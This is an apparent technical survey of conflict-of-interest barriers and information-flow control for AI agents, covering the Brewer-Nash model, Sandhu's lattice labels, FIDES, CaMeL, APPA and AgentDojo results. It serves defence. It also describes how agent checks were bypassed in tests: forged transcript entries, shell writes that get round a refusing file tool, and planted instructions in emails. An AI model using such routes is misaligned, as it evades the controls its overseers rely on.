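Counting by task would catch this if both sessions worked on the same request, and it would also cover helper agents that each do part of the job. Deciding where a task begins and ends is hard, because a user who splits one request into two would get two separate sets of holdings. It is also hard to predict what a task will need. Noyan's design uses a language model to choose an agent's permissions from the initial request, but an agent investigating a fault may discover only after reading the report that it must also inspect and run some code. The system must therefore either interrupt the work or grant broad permissions at the start.

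Counting by user, as Brewer and Nash did, means adding up everything that agents have read or can do on one person's behalf. Sandhu (1992) objected in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* that treating users and the programs that act for them as the same subject makes the model too restrictive in practice. The manager of the advisory firm, for instance, may need one agent to prepare payments and another to approve them, each with its own checks. If both agents' powers count as the manager's, the policy forbids this arrangement.

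If the policy applied to the whole deployment, the firm could not use agents for both oil companies, or have some agents prepare payments while others approve them. Applying it this widely makes sense only for combinations that the firm should never hold anywhere.

The firm can use a different scale for each rule. It could count the oil companies' files by user, since a person who receives answers from two agents can combine them. It could count the payment powers by payment, since no party should both prepare and approve the same transfer. For the leak rule, it could count by session, including any saved notes opened during the session. The firm may also need to count together the holdings of agents that pass information to each other.

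### Finding missing combinations and rules that are too strict

A list can miss a dangerous combination, and there may be many to find. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total, in which 302 of the 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool.

One way to look for gaps is to read the largest holdings the policy permits, those to which nothing can be added without breaking a rule. The advisory firm has only 11 of these, and each of its 122 permitted holdings is one of them or part of one. One of the 11 consists of Oil A's files, Bank A's files, sending, acting unattended and approving payments. The policy permits it because the agent reads no outside content and so has little exposure to prompt injection. But an agent that misunderstood a request could email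 Oil A's plans to the wrong company without anyone checking. The firm wrote its leak rule to guard against attackers, and it may decide to add a rule for honest mistakes.

A list can also be so strict that it stops useful work, and the number of permitted holdings is a poor measure of how much it stops. Suppose the firm forbade the combination of outside content, sending and acting unattended, even when the agent has no client's files. This would remove only two more holdings, leaving 120, and would make the three sets in the leak rule redundant. But an unattended research agent needs those two holdings to browse the web and fill in forms, which is one of the uses that Meta's rule was written to allow.

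Wang and colleagues measured how many false alarms a broad list can produce. They classified 1,520 skills from a public registry by eight capabilities, and found 651 that contained no forbidden set of capabilities on their own. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 22.25% contained at least one forbidden set. A person, helped by two language models, reviewed 200 of these matches. Weighted by how common each forbidden set was, only about 18% of the matches were real risks. For the most common set, reading files and sending data over the network, 2 of 20 matches were real risks.

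Some of these false alarms came from the scanner, which searched for telltale words and code and could mistake a mention of a capability for the capability itself. The items were also broad, since "reading files" covers reading a shopping list as well as a client's accounts. But the estimate implies about 14,000 real risks that checking each skill alone would have missed, so it would be better to define the items more narrowly than to drop the list.

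Noyan describes a similar problem with a rule that forbids an agent from both reading a database and making web requests. The rule is meant to stop leaks, but many companies also use web requests to pass data between internal systems. If the policy has a single item for all web requests, it blocks this traffic too. Splitting the item into requests to internal addresses and requests to public ones lets the policy allow the internal traffic.

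A firm can find such problems before its agents run into them by testing the policy on ordinary tasks. Noyan had a language model write 600 plausible employee requests without seeing the list of permissions, and a separate run worked out which permissions each request needed. At first, 46 requests needed something that the employee's department wasn't allowed to use. Noyan granted the missing permissions in three cases, such as letting finance staff use the issue tracker, and in two others rewrote the policy to send the work by a different route. When Noyan generated the requests again under the revised policy, only three conflicts remained. The same method would work for forbidden combinations, though this experiment tested only limits on departments, and Noyan has not yet tested the full design.

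Noyan also proposes running the policy in an observe-only mode, in which the system logs the actions it would have blocked but lets them through. The firm can see from the log which rules would interrupt legitimate work. Rules in this mode give no protection, so the firm would have to block the most dangerous combinations from the start.

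## Refusing access according to what an agent has already read

Brewer and Nash built their model around a record of what each subject has already read. They used it to work out what a subject may write after reading a client's files and how many subjects a firm needs to serve all its clients, neither of which can be determined from a list of forbidden combinations.

### The access record and the read rule

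Each company's data set belongs to a conflict class and consists of objects, which are individual files about that company. Every object is labeled with the names of its data set and conflict class, so a program can apply the rules without interpreting the file's contents.

The access record, N, is a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. A cell is true if the subject has ever read the object. All the cells start false. When the system grants a read, it changes the corresponding cell to true, and no rule changes it back.

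Before granting a read, the system compares the requested object r with every object c that the subject has already read. Each comparison has to meet at least one of two conditions:

- class(c) ≠ class(r), meaning that the two objects come from different conflict classes.
- set(c) = set(r), meaning that they concern the same company.

An agent that has read nothing can read anything first. If it reads Oil A, it loses access to Oil B, and vice versa.

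Brewer and Nash's first theorem is that once a subject has read an object, it can read only objects from the same data set or from other conflict classes. Their second is that a subject can read at most one data set in each class. To prove the second, suppose that a subject has read objects a and b, which belong to the same class but to different data sets. It must have read one of them first, say a. When it then asked for b, the system would have compared b with a and refused access, because b is neither in a's data set nor in a different class. The subject therefore can't have read both.

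The proof assumes that one read comes before the other, but many agents send several tool calls at once. If the enforcement point checks requests for Oil A and Oil B against the same empty row, and only then updates the row, it will grant both. To prevent this, it has to check and record each read as a single step.

The second theorem also requires the existing record to comply with the read rule already, a premise that Brewer and Nash didn't state. Capozucca and colleagues found this when they rewrote the model precisely enough for software to check its proofs. An empty record always complies, but one that a firm has imported from an older system or edited by hand may not.

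### Why the model also limits writing

The read rule alone doesn't keep rivals' secrets apart. Suppose one agent has read the files of Oil A and Bank A, and another has read those of Oil B and Bank A, as the rule allows. If the first agent copied Oil A's plans into one of Bank A's files, the second could read them there and would then know both oil companies' secrets, even though the record would show that it had read only the files of Oil B and Bank A.

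Brewer and Nash therefore added a write rule. A subject may write to an object only if the read rule would let it read that object, and only if all the unsanitised data it has read comes from the same data set as that object. Capozucca and colleagues note that the second condition implies the first, so a program needs to check only the second.

Sanitised data is information altered so that it no longer reveals which company it concerns. An analyst working for one oil company may need to compare its costs with those of the rest of the industry, and the read rule would prevent this comparison without sanitised data. The model puts all sanitised data in one data set with its own conflict class. Nothing conflicts with it, so every subject may read it. Brewer and Nash assumed that effective sanitisation is possible, provided there is enough data to stop readers from working out where it came from.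 A firm with only two oil clients doesn't have enough, because an agent working for Oil A will know that the other anonymous figures belong to the second client.

The write rule also determines who can produce sanitised data. An agent that has read Oil A's files can't write to the sanitised data set, because that is a different data set from Oil A's. This applies to every subject that has read any client's files, so the firm needs a sanitising program exempt from the rule. The firm can have the agent remove the names before saving its notes only if it trusts the agent with that exemption.

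Brewer and Nash's fourth theorem is that under these rules unsanitised information stays inside its own data set, while sanitised information can flow anywhere. The trace below shows the rules applied to one session at the advisory firm.

| Request | Clients read so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read Oil A's plans | None | Granted, because there is nothing to conflict with |
| Write a note in Oil A's files | Oil A | Granted, because all it has read is Oil A's |
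| Read Bank A's loan terms | Oil A | Granted, because banks are a different class |
| Read Oil B's plans | Oil A and Bank A | Refused, because Oil B is in Oil A's class |
| Write a note in Oil A's files | Oil A and Bank A | Refused, because it could carry Bank A's information |
| Write a note in Bank A's files | Oil A and Bank A | Refused, because it could carry Oil A's information |
| Write to the sanitised data set | Oil A and Bank A | Refused, because it could carry either client's information |

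The model covers only files inside the system, so the firm must decide how to apply it to email. The firm could treat a client's own mailbox as part of that client's data set, and any other outside address as a file that anyone can read. The session could then email Oil A after reading only Oil A's plans, but it couldn't email anyone once it had also read Bank A's loan terms.

### Write access that disappears

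The session in the trace asked twice to write a note in Oil A's files. It was allowed the first time and refused the second, because it had read Bank A's loan terms in between. No entry in the record shows that it lost the permission. Capozucca and colleagues consider this the model's most distinctive feature and one that readers easily miss.

Sandhu pointed out that under these rules, a subject that has read one company's files can write only to that company's data set, and one that has read two companies' files can't write at all. Sandhu concluded that such a system would be useful only as a read-only store of confidential information. For example, an agent at the advisory firm could compare Oil A's plans with Bank A's loan terms but couldn't save the comparison anywhere.

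Capozucca and colleagues keep a second table, W, of the objects each subject may currently write to, which makes the loss of write access visible. When a subject with write access to Oil A asks to read Bank A, the system can either refuse the read or grant it and delete the write permission from W. They suggest asking the user, who may prefer to keep editing one client's files. An agent working unattended has nobody to ask, so the firm should choose a default. Refusing the read is probably better in the middle of a task, because otherwise the agent may discover only at the end that it can't save its work.

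They also tested a weaker version, in which the system grants the second read and leaves the write permission in place. Using the checking software, they found that this version breaks the write rule and allows the leak that Brewer and Nash had described. A subject gets permission to write to Bank A's files, reads Oil B's, and copies Oil B's plans into Bank A's folder, where an agent that has already read Oil A's files can find them.

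An agent system could easily end up with this weaker version by accident. The agent may obtain a token for writing to Bank A's folder at the start of its session, and the storage service may accept that token for hours without consulting the enforcement point. Deleting the entry in W then doesn't stop the agent from writing to the folder unless the firm also cancels the token. A similar problem arises with tools that read and write in a single call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. If the system checked only what the agent had read before the call, it would allow the email, so it also has to count what the call itself will read.

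The original paper doesn't make clear whether permission to write also gives permission to read. If it doesn't, a subject that has read nothing may write to any client's files, because it has no secrets to leak. Once it reads one client's files, it can write only within that client's data set, and once it reads a second client's files, it can't write at all. Capozucca and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which interpretation was right, but showed that both are safe. The more permissive interpretation would let an agent file public market research in every client's folder before opening any of them. This interpretation would be unsafe if the agent's instructions already contained a client's secret, or if the firm had trained the model on client files.

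To check the fourth theorem, Capozucca and colleagues had to define a flow of information, which Brewer and Nash had not done. They defined it as a chain in which a subject reads one object and later writes to another, a second subject reads that object and writes to a third, and so on. The chain can continue after the first subject loses write access, since the information has already moved. The theorem holds under this definition, and they also completed machine-checked proofs of the other three. They left for later work the stronger result that no subject can receive two rivals' information indirectly.

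### Whether military labels can express the policy

Brewer and Nash claimed that the Bell-LaPadula model, the military scheme of clearances and need-to-know lists, cannot correctly represent their policy. They tested this on nine companies divided into three conflict classes, each containing three rivals. A permitted list contains the sanitised data and one company from each class, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible lists. If an administrator assigns each analyst one of these lists at the start, Bell-LaPadula's ordinary rules will keep rivals' files apart.

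Fixed lists are hard to change safely. If User A has to cover for the sick colleague, the manager can safely replace company 2 with its competitor, company 8, on User A's list only if User A has never opened company 2's files, and the list doesn't show whether that is true. Fixed lists also prevent analysts from choosing which company to read first. An administrator could restore that choice by putting all nine companies on everyone's list, but then nothing would stop an analyst from reading two rivals' files. Brewer and Nash concluded that Bell-LaPadula could express either the free choice or the ban on reading rivals' files, but not both.

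Sandhu replied with a different kind of label, with one slot for each conflict class. Each slot names one company in that class or is empty. The advisory firm has two oil clients and one bank, so the oil slot has three possible values and the bank slot has two, giving six labels. They range from the empty label, for public information, to [Oil A, Bank A] and [Oil B, Bank A]. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a single smallest label that covers both. Combining [Oil A, empty] with [empty, Bank A] gives [Oil A, Bank A]. Combining Oil A with Oil B gives a top label, which the system never assigns to anyone.

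In Sandhu's scheme, a new user starts with the empty label, and the label rises as the user reads. The system refuses any read that would raise the label to the top. The manager in the example can now check User A's label to see whether the slot for company 2's class is still empty.

Each program a user runs has a fixed label, which it inherits from the session in which it starts. Jane, whose own label is [Oil A, Bank A], chooses a session's label when she logs in. Her programs then follow the Bell-LaPadula rules: a program may read an object if the program's label covers the object's label, and may write to an object if the object's label covers the program's. Jane can read and write Oil A's files in a session labelled [Oil A, empty], and Bank A's files in one labelled [empty, Bank A]. The original write rule would have stopped her from saving anything. If she needs to compare the two clients,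 she can open a session labelled [Oil A, Bank A] and save a memo with that label, which the system won't show to anyone who has read Oil B's files.

Sandhu's construction shows that Bell-LaPadula's read and write rules can enforce the policy if the labels have the right structure, so Brewer and Nash's claim that they cannot was too strong. But the construction works only because each user's label rises with every new company, so the label records what the user has read. Brewer and Nash had said that Bell-LaPadula lacked this information. A firm therefore has to keep a history whichever notation it uses. Wei and Xiong see access control based on the history of the data as a descendant of these early models, and they note that research on agents has yet to fully absorb it.

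### What counts as the subject

Sandhu's version is useful in practice because it treats people and programs differently. Jane's own label still rises with everything she reads in any session, so the version doesn't reopen the two-program loophole that Brewer and Nash warned about. Only the limits on writing apply to each session separately.

Sandhu justified the difference by pointing to what a computer can and can't prevent. Software can't stop a consultant from telephoning a newspaper to leak a client's plans, so the firm has to trust its consultants. The write rule protects against a Trojan horse, a program that secretly does something its user doesn't want. Even if Jane is honest, an infected text editor could copy Oil A's plans into Bank A's files.

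An agent that follows a planted instruction is much like the infected editor, because it uses Jane's authority to serve an outsider. The firm should therefore apply the write rule to each agent session. It should apply the read rule to each session and to each person, since Jane can combine answers from different sessions. When an agent shows Jane an answer, the firm has to update her record as if she had opened the files herself.

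An orchestrator is harder to classify, but it should count as a program, with the write rule applying to every instruction it sends. It starts sessions, gives them instructions and reads their results, as Jane does in Sandhu's scheme. But Sandhu lets Jane work in both Oil A's session and Bank A's because the firm trusts her not to type one client's secrets into the other's session. The firm has no such reason to trust an orchestrator, which may pass on anything in its context and may obey text planted in a result.

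Two sessions are separate subjects only if nothing that one has read can reach the other without passing the enforcement point. If both can open the same unlabelled folder of notes, they count as one subject, even if each has its own row in the record. The enforcement point must also assign session identities itself, because an agent that could name its own session could get an empty row by choosing a new name.

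Sandhu's fixed session labels are also worth copying. Under the original read rule, a session's first read in a conflict class fixes its choice of company. An agent that opens the wrong oil company's file, by mistake or because it followed an instruction in an email, then can't do the work it was started for. Fixed labels leave the free choice with Jane instead of the agent. If the firm sets the session's label to Oil A when she makes her request, the system will refuse the mistaken read of Oil B and the agent can carry on.

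History checks supplement ordinary permissions. Brewer and Nash extended their model so that a read also requires the user to have the right to run the program and the program to have the right to access the object. A payroll tool without permission to access client files therefore cannot read them, even when the session's history would allow it.

### New sessions are cheap, but somebody has to read the results

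Brewer and Nash's third theorem is that reading every data set in a conflict class takes at least as many subjects as there are data sets. A firm that advises five rival car makers needs at least five analysts, because each analyst can read only one car maker's files.

Five analysts may not be enough in practice. Brewer and Nash describe five analysts who each work on a different car maker and have all chosen to read Oil A's files too. None of them can now read Oil B's files, so the firm has to find a sixth analyst. The firm could have avoided this by planning who would read what, but the model lets each analyst choose.

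A firm that uses agents can cheaply start a new session for every client and every task, so the theorem does little to constrain the agents. It still applies to the people who read their answers. If the firm counts what each person has learned, it needs five different people, or five separate teams, to read the answers about five rival car makers.

New sessions also don't help with work that has to combine both clients' information. Suppose an orchestrator has one session summarise Oil A's plans and another summarise Oil B's, and each reports back. Both sessions comply with the read rule. But under the write rule the first summary belongs to Oil A's data set, so reading it counts as reading Oil A's data. Once the orchestrator has read it, the system must refuse it the second summary. If the system checks only files and lets agents pass each other results without labels, the orchestrator will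 have both companies' plans in its context without having opened a client file.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a similar example from finance. An advisory agent reads data about a pending deal and delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. The reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the restricted data. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself. They propose a ledger, shared by all the organisation's agents, that records which side of each barrier an agent has touched and which agents have delegated work to each other. The barrier rule is checked against this ledger before every action, because one agent's own history isn't enough to decide a case like this. The proposal is conceptual, and they report no tests of it.

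A firm can often avoid the conflict by giving the orchestrator less to read. Each session could save its summary in the client's folder and tell the orchestrator only that the job is finished. The firm could also run a separate orchestrator for each client and use a simple scheduling program to manage job numbers and deadlines across them.

If the orchestrator needs some of the content, the firm can restrict its format. In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, a parent agent can specify a form before its child reads anything risky. The form accepts yes-or-no answers, numbers within a set range and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. This leaves little room for planted instructions to reach the parent, but the answers can still do harm. A yes or no to "Is Oil A about to make a bid?" may reveal the whole secret. Kravchenko and colleagues say that checking answers against the form doesn't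 declassify them, so someone at the firm still has to decide whether each field counts as sanitised data.

The orchestrator's instructions can leak information, as can its inputs. If it has read Oil A's summary and then tells Oil B's session to examine a particular gas field, the choice of field may reveal Oil A's interest in it. The German banks' risk departments may have informed traders in the same way, by changing a limit without giving a reason.

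### Agents that start other agents

When an agent starts another, the new agent's record can't begin empty. How much the child agent learns from its parent varies between systems. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) distinguishes children that receive all of the parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, according to *Capture the lifecycle* (2026), a forked sub-agent begins with a snapshot of its parent's history. The specialist agents in the star-shaped systems tested in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) start fresh on every call and see only the text that the orchestrator passes to them.

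A child with a copy of its parent's history knows what the parent has read. A child that starts afresh may also know some of it, because the parent wrote its instructions. For example, a parent that has read Oil A's plans could ask a new agent, "What would Oil B lose if a rival bought the northern field next month?" The child could learn something about Oil A from the question alone. A child should therefore inherit the parent's full access record whenever the parent has written or chosen any part of its instructions. Kravchenko and colleagues apply the same rule to forked agents, arguing that a parent could otherwise launder confidential data through a child with a clean label.

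The same reasoning leads to rules for the rest of the child's life:

- The child's own reads go on the child's record. They don't affect the parent or the parent's other children until information passes between them.
- Every later message, in either direction, adds the sender's record to the recipient's. The enforcement point refuses the message if the combined record would contain two rivals.
- If the parent discards the child without reading its result, the parent's record stays as it was. Any email the child sent or file it changed remains in the firm's log.
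- A person's approval of an action by the parent doesn't cover the same action by the child, or the reverse.

Under the original write rule, a parent that has read both Oil A's and Bank A's files may not write anything, including instructions to a child. With Sandhu's combined labels, the parent can send instructions labeled [Oil A, Bank A], and the child starts with both clients on its record.

Inheriting a record is different from inheriting permissions. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that sub-agents inherit their parents' permissions. A sub-agent can then do whatever its parent can. A barrier doesn't require this, and it may give the sub-agent more authority than its task needs. An inherited record instead restricts the sub-agent by ruling out files it could otherwise have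 opened.

Under these rules, an orchestrator can start agents for more clients if it reads as little as possible itself. Once it has opened Oil A's files, every agent it starts is barred from Oil B, but if it leaves all the client files to its children, it can keep starting agents for either company. Tests by Kravchenko and colleagues give a rough idea of how much disposable children help. On 20 corporate tasks, their system completed about 88% of attempts with the GPT-5.6 Luna model, but 56.5% when it could not hand risky reads to a child. No attack succeeded in either case. The tasks concerned planted instructions and leaks rather than rival clients, so the figures for a conflict-of-interest barrier could be quite different.

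### When a reset clears the record

Brewer and Nash's record of what someone has read is permanent. That is right for people but would be needlessly strict for agents that can be reset. The firm can give a new session an empty row in that record only if nothing the old session read can reach the new one, whether through saved memory, an unread message or a child agent that is still running.

The simplest approach is never to erase a row. When a session ends, the system closes its row, keeps it for auditors and starts a new one for the next session. If the new session opens a saved note, the system adds the note's label to that session's row, just as it would for a client file. If someone resumes the old session, the system reopens its row.

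Sandhu added in a footnote that users who have already seen company information elsewhere should enter the system with a label that reflects it. Similarly, if a firm trains a model on Oil A's files, every session that uses the model should start with Oil A on its record, and no reset can remove the entry. A firm that trains one model on the files of both oil companies can't use it for either of them without breaking the read rule.

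The agent must not be able to alter the record of what it has read. Li and colleagues inserted a forged entry into saved transcripts, and all three coding agents accepted it as a message from the user when they resumed the session. If a firm kept its access record in the transcript, anyone who could edit the file could remove Oil A from the record. This is another reason to keep the record at the enforcement point.

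The record also has to include every read. In the same tests, an agent whose file tool refused to write a file could write it through the shell, the program that runs typed commands, because the access checks were in the individual tools. If an agent can also read files through the shell, N will not include those reads, and the theorems will hold for the record even while the agent has both companies' files in its context. The firm should therefore check access where the files are stored, because every tool has to go through that point.

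## Keeping data in compartments and tracking where it goes

The access record in the Brewer-Nash model shows which clients' data a session has read, but not who may receive a particular draft. A draft about Oil A's budget, for example, might be suitable only for Oil A's finance director and two of the advisory firm's staff. A system can enforce such limits by labeling every document and deriving each draft's label from the labels of the documents used to write it. Security engineers call this information-flow control.

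### Labels and how they combine

Each need-to-know compartment has a list of the people whose work requires access to it. If a document belongs to two compartments, only people on both lists may read it. A computer can directly store the set of people allowed to read that document.

Designs for agents usually add a level of trust, because an agent can be misled by what it reads as well as leak it. In APPA, the system built by Kravchenko and colleagues, a label is a pair (R, t). R is the set of permitted readers and t is a position on a scale, such as suspicious (1) or trusted (2). A draft that draws on two documents gets the label

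(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)),

meaning the readers the two documents have in common and the lower of their trust levels.

Suppose four people may read Oil A's drilling budget: Jane, Priya and Tom at the advisory firm, and Nina, Oil A's finance director. The budget's trust level is 2. A contractor then emails a quote that only Jane, Priya and Sam may read. The quote's trust level is 1 because it came from outside. A comparison of the two documents has the label ({Jane, Priya}, 1). Tom and Nina can't read it because it might reveal the quote, and Sam can't because it might reveal the budget. The trust level falls to 1 because a planted sentence in the quote could have shaped the whole comparison.

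*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a more detailed trust label that lists everyone who could have written to a document. When a draft is based on two documents, its label is the union of their lists. If A, B and C could edit one document and B, C and D could edit the other, any of the four might have influenced the draft. A firm could then allow a payment only if everyone listed on its label is on the firm's staff.

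### One session from first read to refusal

The session's context needs a label too, because anything in it can affect what the model writes next. Suppose Jane asks an agent to compare the budget with the quote. Her firm allows only permitted readers to receive a message and only a trusted session to prepare a payment.

| Step | Readers afterwards | Trust afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
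| Receive Jane's request | Anyone | 2 | None needed |
| Read Oil A's budget | Jane, Priya, Tom, Nina | 2 | Granted |
| Email a budget summary to Nina | Jane, Priya, Tom, Nina | 2 | Sent, because Nina may read the budget |
| Read the contractor's quote | Jane, Priya | 1 | Granted |
| Email the comparison to Nina | Jane, Priya | 1 | Refused, because Nina may not read the quote |
| Email the comparison to Priya | Jane, Priya | 1 | Sent, because Priya may read both documents |
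| Prepare a payment to the contractor | Jane, Priya | 1 | Refused, because the session is no longer trusted |

The enforcement point doesn't inspect the text of the comparison. It would block the second email to Nina even if the agent had left out every figure from the quote, because it can't determine which parts of the context influenced the text. It allows the email to Priya although a planted instruction might have prompted it, but at worst she learns something she was already entitled to read.

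*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule for messages. A message can go out if all its recipients are permitted readers or if the session is still trusted, on the assumption that an agent nobody has tampered with is doing what its user wants. This rule is too loose for a barrier between clients, because a trusted session can still send Oil A's budget to the wrong address by mistake. The firm should check that the recipients of every message are permitted readers.

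### Why a long session ends up unable to act

Reading can only remove names from a session's label and lower its level of trust. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once the system has refused a message because of its label, further reading can never make that message acceptable. If the five people above were the only possible readers, the label could tighten at most six times, once for each name and once for the single level of trust it could lose. After that the agent could still read and write, but it couldn't send anything to anyone.

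This problem comes up quickly in ordinary office work. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' test tasks, an agent must check an employee's personnel record, log a ticket and send a routine notice to all staff. The notice contains nothing from the record, but once the agent has read the record, the session is no longer allowed to send anything it writes to all staff.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* uses AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings, to measure how labels and checks affect an agent's performance. With GPT-4o and no checks, 152 attacks succeeded. With labels and checks, none did, but the agent completed far fewer tasks in three of the four settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and its last row is for FIDES, the paper's own design.

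| Protection | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Travel tasks escaped because most of their tools could run in an untrusted session as long as no confidential data got out.

### FIDES: hiding restricted data from the planner

Microsoft's FIDES tries to keep restricted data away from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns something that would make the session's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and ordinary software fills in the contents. An agent can therefore forward three emails to a colleague without reading them.

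Some tasks do depend on what the data says. For those, the planner can put questions to a second, isolated model that has no tools. Suppose a user asks the agent to look through three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The planner fetches the emails and sees only a variable name.
2. It asks the isolated model whether any email requests a meeting, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
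3. It reads the answer, which is yes.
4. It has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into a second hidden variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

An attacker who wrote one of the emails can still put a false meeting in the calendar, but can't get the planner to reset a password, because the planner has seen only one word from the attacker. The planner may also open a variable in full, but the session then takes on that variable's label.

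Hiding data cut successful attacks from 152 to 21 even with the checks off, and turning the checks on stopped the rest. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than labels and checks alone, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. GPT-4o often confused the variables, which explains much of FIDES's poor result on the travel tasks. Switching to o1 raised that result from 41% to 68%.

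These tests are less informative about barriers between clients. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attackers used, but a firm won't have a list of those fields. They also created hidden variables only for untrusted data, never because a document had few permitted readers. An office where every file has a different set of readers could see more refusals than the table suggests.

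FIDES also tracks where data goes, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choices. An agent that has read Oil A's plans could still reveal them through its choice of which public map to request. Preventing such leaks would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads anything confidential, which the researchers judged too restrictive.

Completion rates alone understate the benefit of labels because they leave out the work of supervising the agent, so Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals. With the o3-mini model, an agent that asked a person to confirm every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Labels reduced this to about 32 and FIDES to 19, since the agent had to ask only when an action failed a check. FIDES finished 50.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for the agent without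 labels. Their own system, Prudentia, adds to FIDES by giving the planner the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. It finished 59.1% of the tasks without any approval.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL separates planning from reading more strictly. The planner writes its whole plan as a small program before it sees any data, so text planted in an email can't add a step. The system also checks each tool call according to where the call's data came from. The drawback, as Kolluri and colleagues explain, is that the plan can't depend on what the tools return. An agent asked to "do whatever is on today's to-do list" can't write its plan until it has read the list.

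The plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which most developers can read. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's loose handling of data types and errors makes it hard to prove, before a plan runs, where its information will go.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four recent models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks with its policies on and 13 to 17 with them off. Their own system, ELBA, completed 8 to 10 with policies on. An ELBA agent can write a short program, look at the result and write another, and every program stays under the same restrictions or tighter ones. ELBA took about three times as long to run as CaMeL. The two systems used different policies from each other and from the FIDES tests, so the figures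 allow only a rough comparison of the designs.

Across 105 task-attack pairs, no attack succeeded against either system, even with the policies off. Kravchenko and colleagues found the same with GPT-5.6 Luna, which obeyed no planted instruction in 160 unprotected AgentDojo runs. Current models resist these older attacks without a barrier, so a perfect score on them is not evidence that the barrier works.

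Zhou and colleagues got around this by altering ELBA so that any helper agent that read a planted instruction would carry it out. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of the attacks then succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attempts per model succeeded, but the share of users' tasks that the agents completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. A test of this kind is worth asking for when buying a barrier, because it measures what the barrier stops after the model has failed. Zhou and colleagues didn't run it on CaMeL, though they expect CaMeL's separation to block such attacks as well.

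### APPA: checking first and reading in a branch

Before a tool call runs, APPA works out what the session's label would be afterward and checks that label. It then checks what the tool returned before letting it into the context, because a tool may return more than its description covers. Many tools have no description. APPA marks their results "unknown" and lets the agent work with them, but refuses a sensitive action that depends on an unknown label unless an approved program can supply the missing label.

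A refusal lists ways the agent may be able to proceed, which are to complete a missing step, obtain approval for that one call, run a trusted program that removes the sensitive part, or do the risky reading in a disposable branch. The last option suits an agent that handles reports from a public bug tracker and then updates an internal database. A child agent reads the web page and fills in a fixed form with the ticket number, severity and component, because the parent would lose the trust it needs for the database if it read the page itself. The parent keeps its label if the firm has decided in advance to trust such answers.

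Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models from 2026 on two sets of tasks. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks that involve poisoned memory, hijacked agents and stolen data. Bench-Corp, which they wrote themselves, has 20 longer corporate tasks. They compared APPA with two FIDES configurations and with unprotected agents. The table shows the range across models and prompts.

| Protection | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks succeeding | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks succeeding |
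|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83–98% | 12–67% | 87–94% | 26–45% |
| FIDES configurations | 24–74% | 0–31% | 36–46% | 26–35% |
| APPA | 64–77% | 0% | 87–91% | 0% |

The Bench-Corp result is impressive, since APPA lost almost no useful work. But the tasks test the features APPA has, and Kravchenko and colleagues also wrote the FIDES policies, which didn't include rules about exact recipients, the order of steps or one-time actions. A better FIDES policy would probably have stopped more. On AgentThreatBench, which other people designed, APPA lost more useful work, although some of its failures were correct answers that lacked the exact phrase the scoring program required.

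A smaller test, more directly relevant to compartments, required agents to deliver a record to someone entitled to it and withhold it from someone who wasn't. APPA blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries and made 24 of the 30 authorised ones. The two FIDES configurations also blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries, but they blocked every authorised one too, because their policies didn't link each record to its own recipients.

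Much of APPA's usefulness comes from the remedies it suggests. When Kravchenko and colleagues stopped the agent from using them, GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 35% of its Bench-Corp attempts, even fewer than it had without child branches. No attack succeeded, so the only loss was in useful work.

### Refusing an action because of what has already happened

Labels describe the information in a session, but some rules depend on what the agent has done. For these, APPA keeps a log of effects, such as "sent the release announcement", and never removes entries. A tool's policy can include the condition no_prior(k), which allows a call only if effect k isn't in the log. In one Bench-Corp task, a user asks the agent to email a release announcement to the customer team and then to an archive, but the policy allows only one release. The first email adds the release to the log, so APPA refuses the second.

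Like the Brewer-Nash read rule, this refuses actions based on history, but it covers any recorded effect. A firm could reproduce the read rule by logging "opened Oil A's files" as an effect and giving Oil B's files the condition no_prior(opened Oil A's files), then doing the same with Oil A and Oil B swapped.

It would be stricter than the original, however, because a parent agent and all its branches share one log. Sharing the log prevents an agent from sending a second announcement by asking a child to do it. But if a child opened Oil A's files and the parent discarded the child without reading its answer, the log would still bar the parent from Oil B. The firm would do better to use no_prior for outward acts such as emails and payments, and labels or separate access records for what each session has read.

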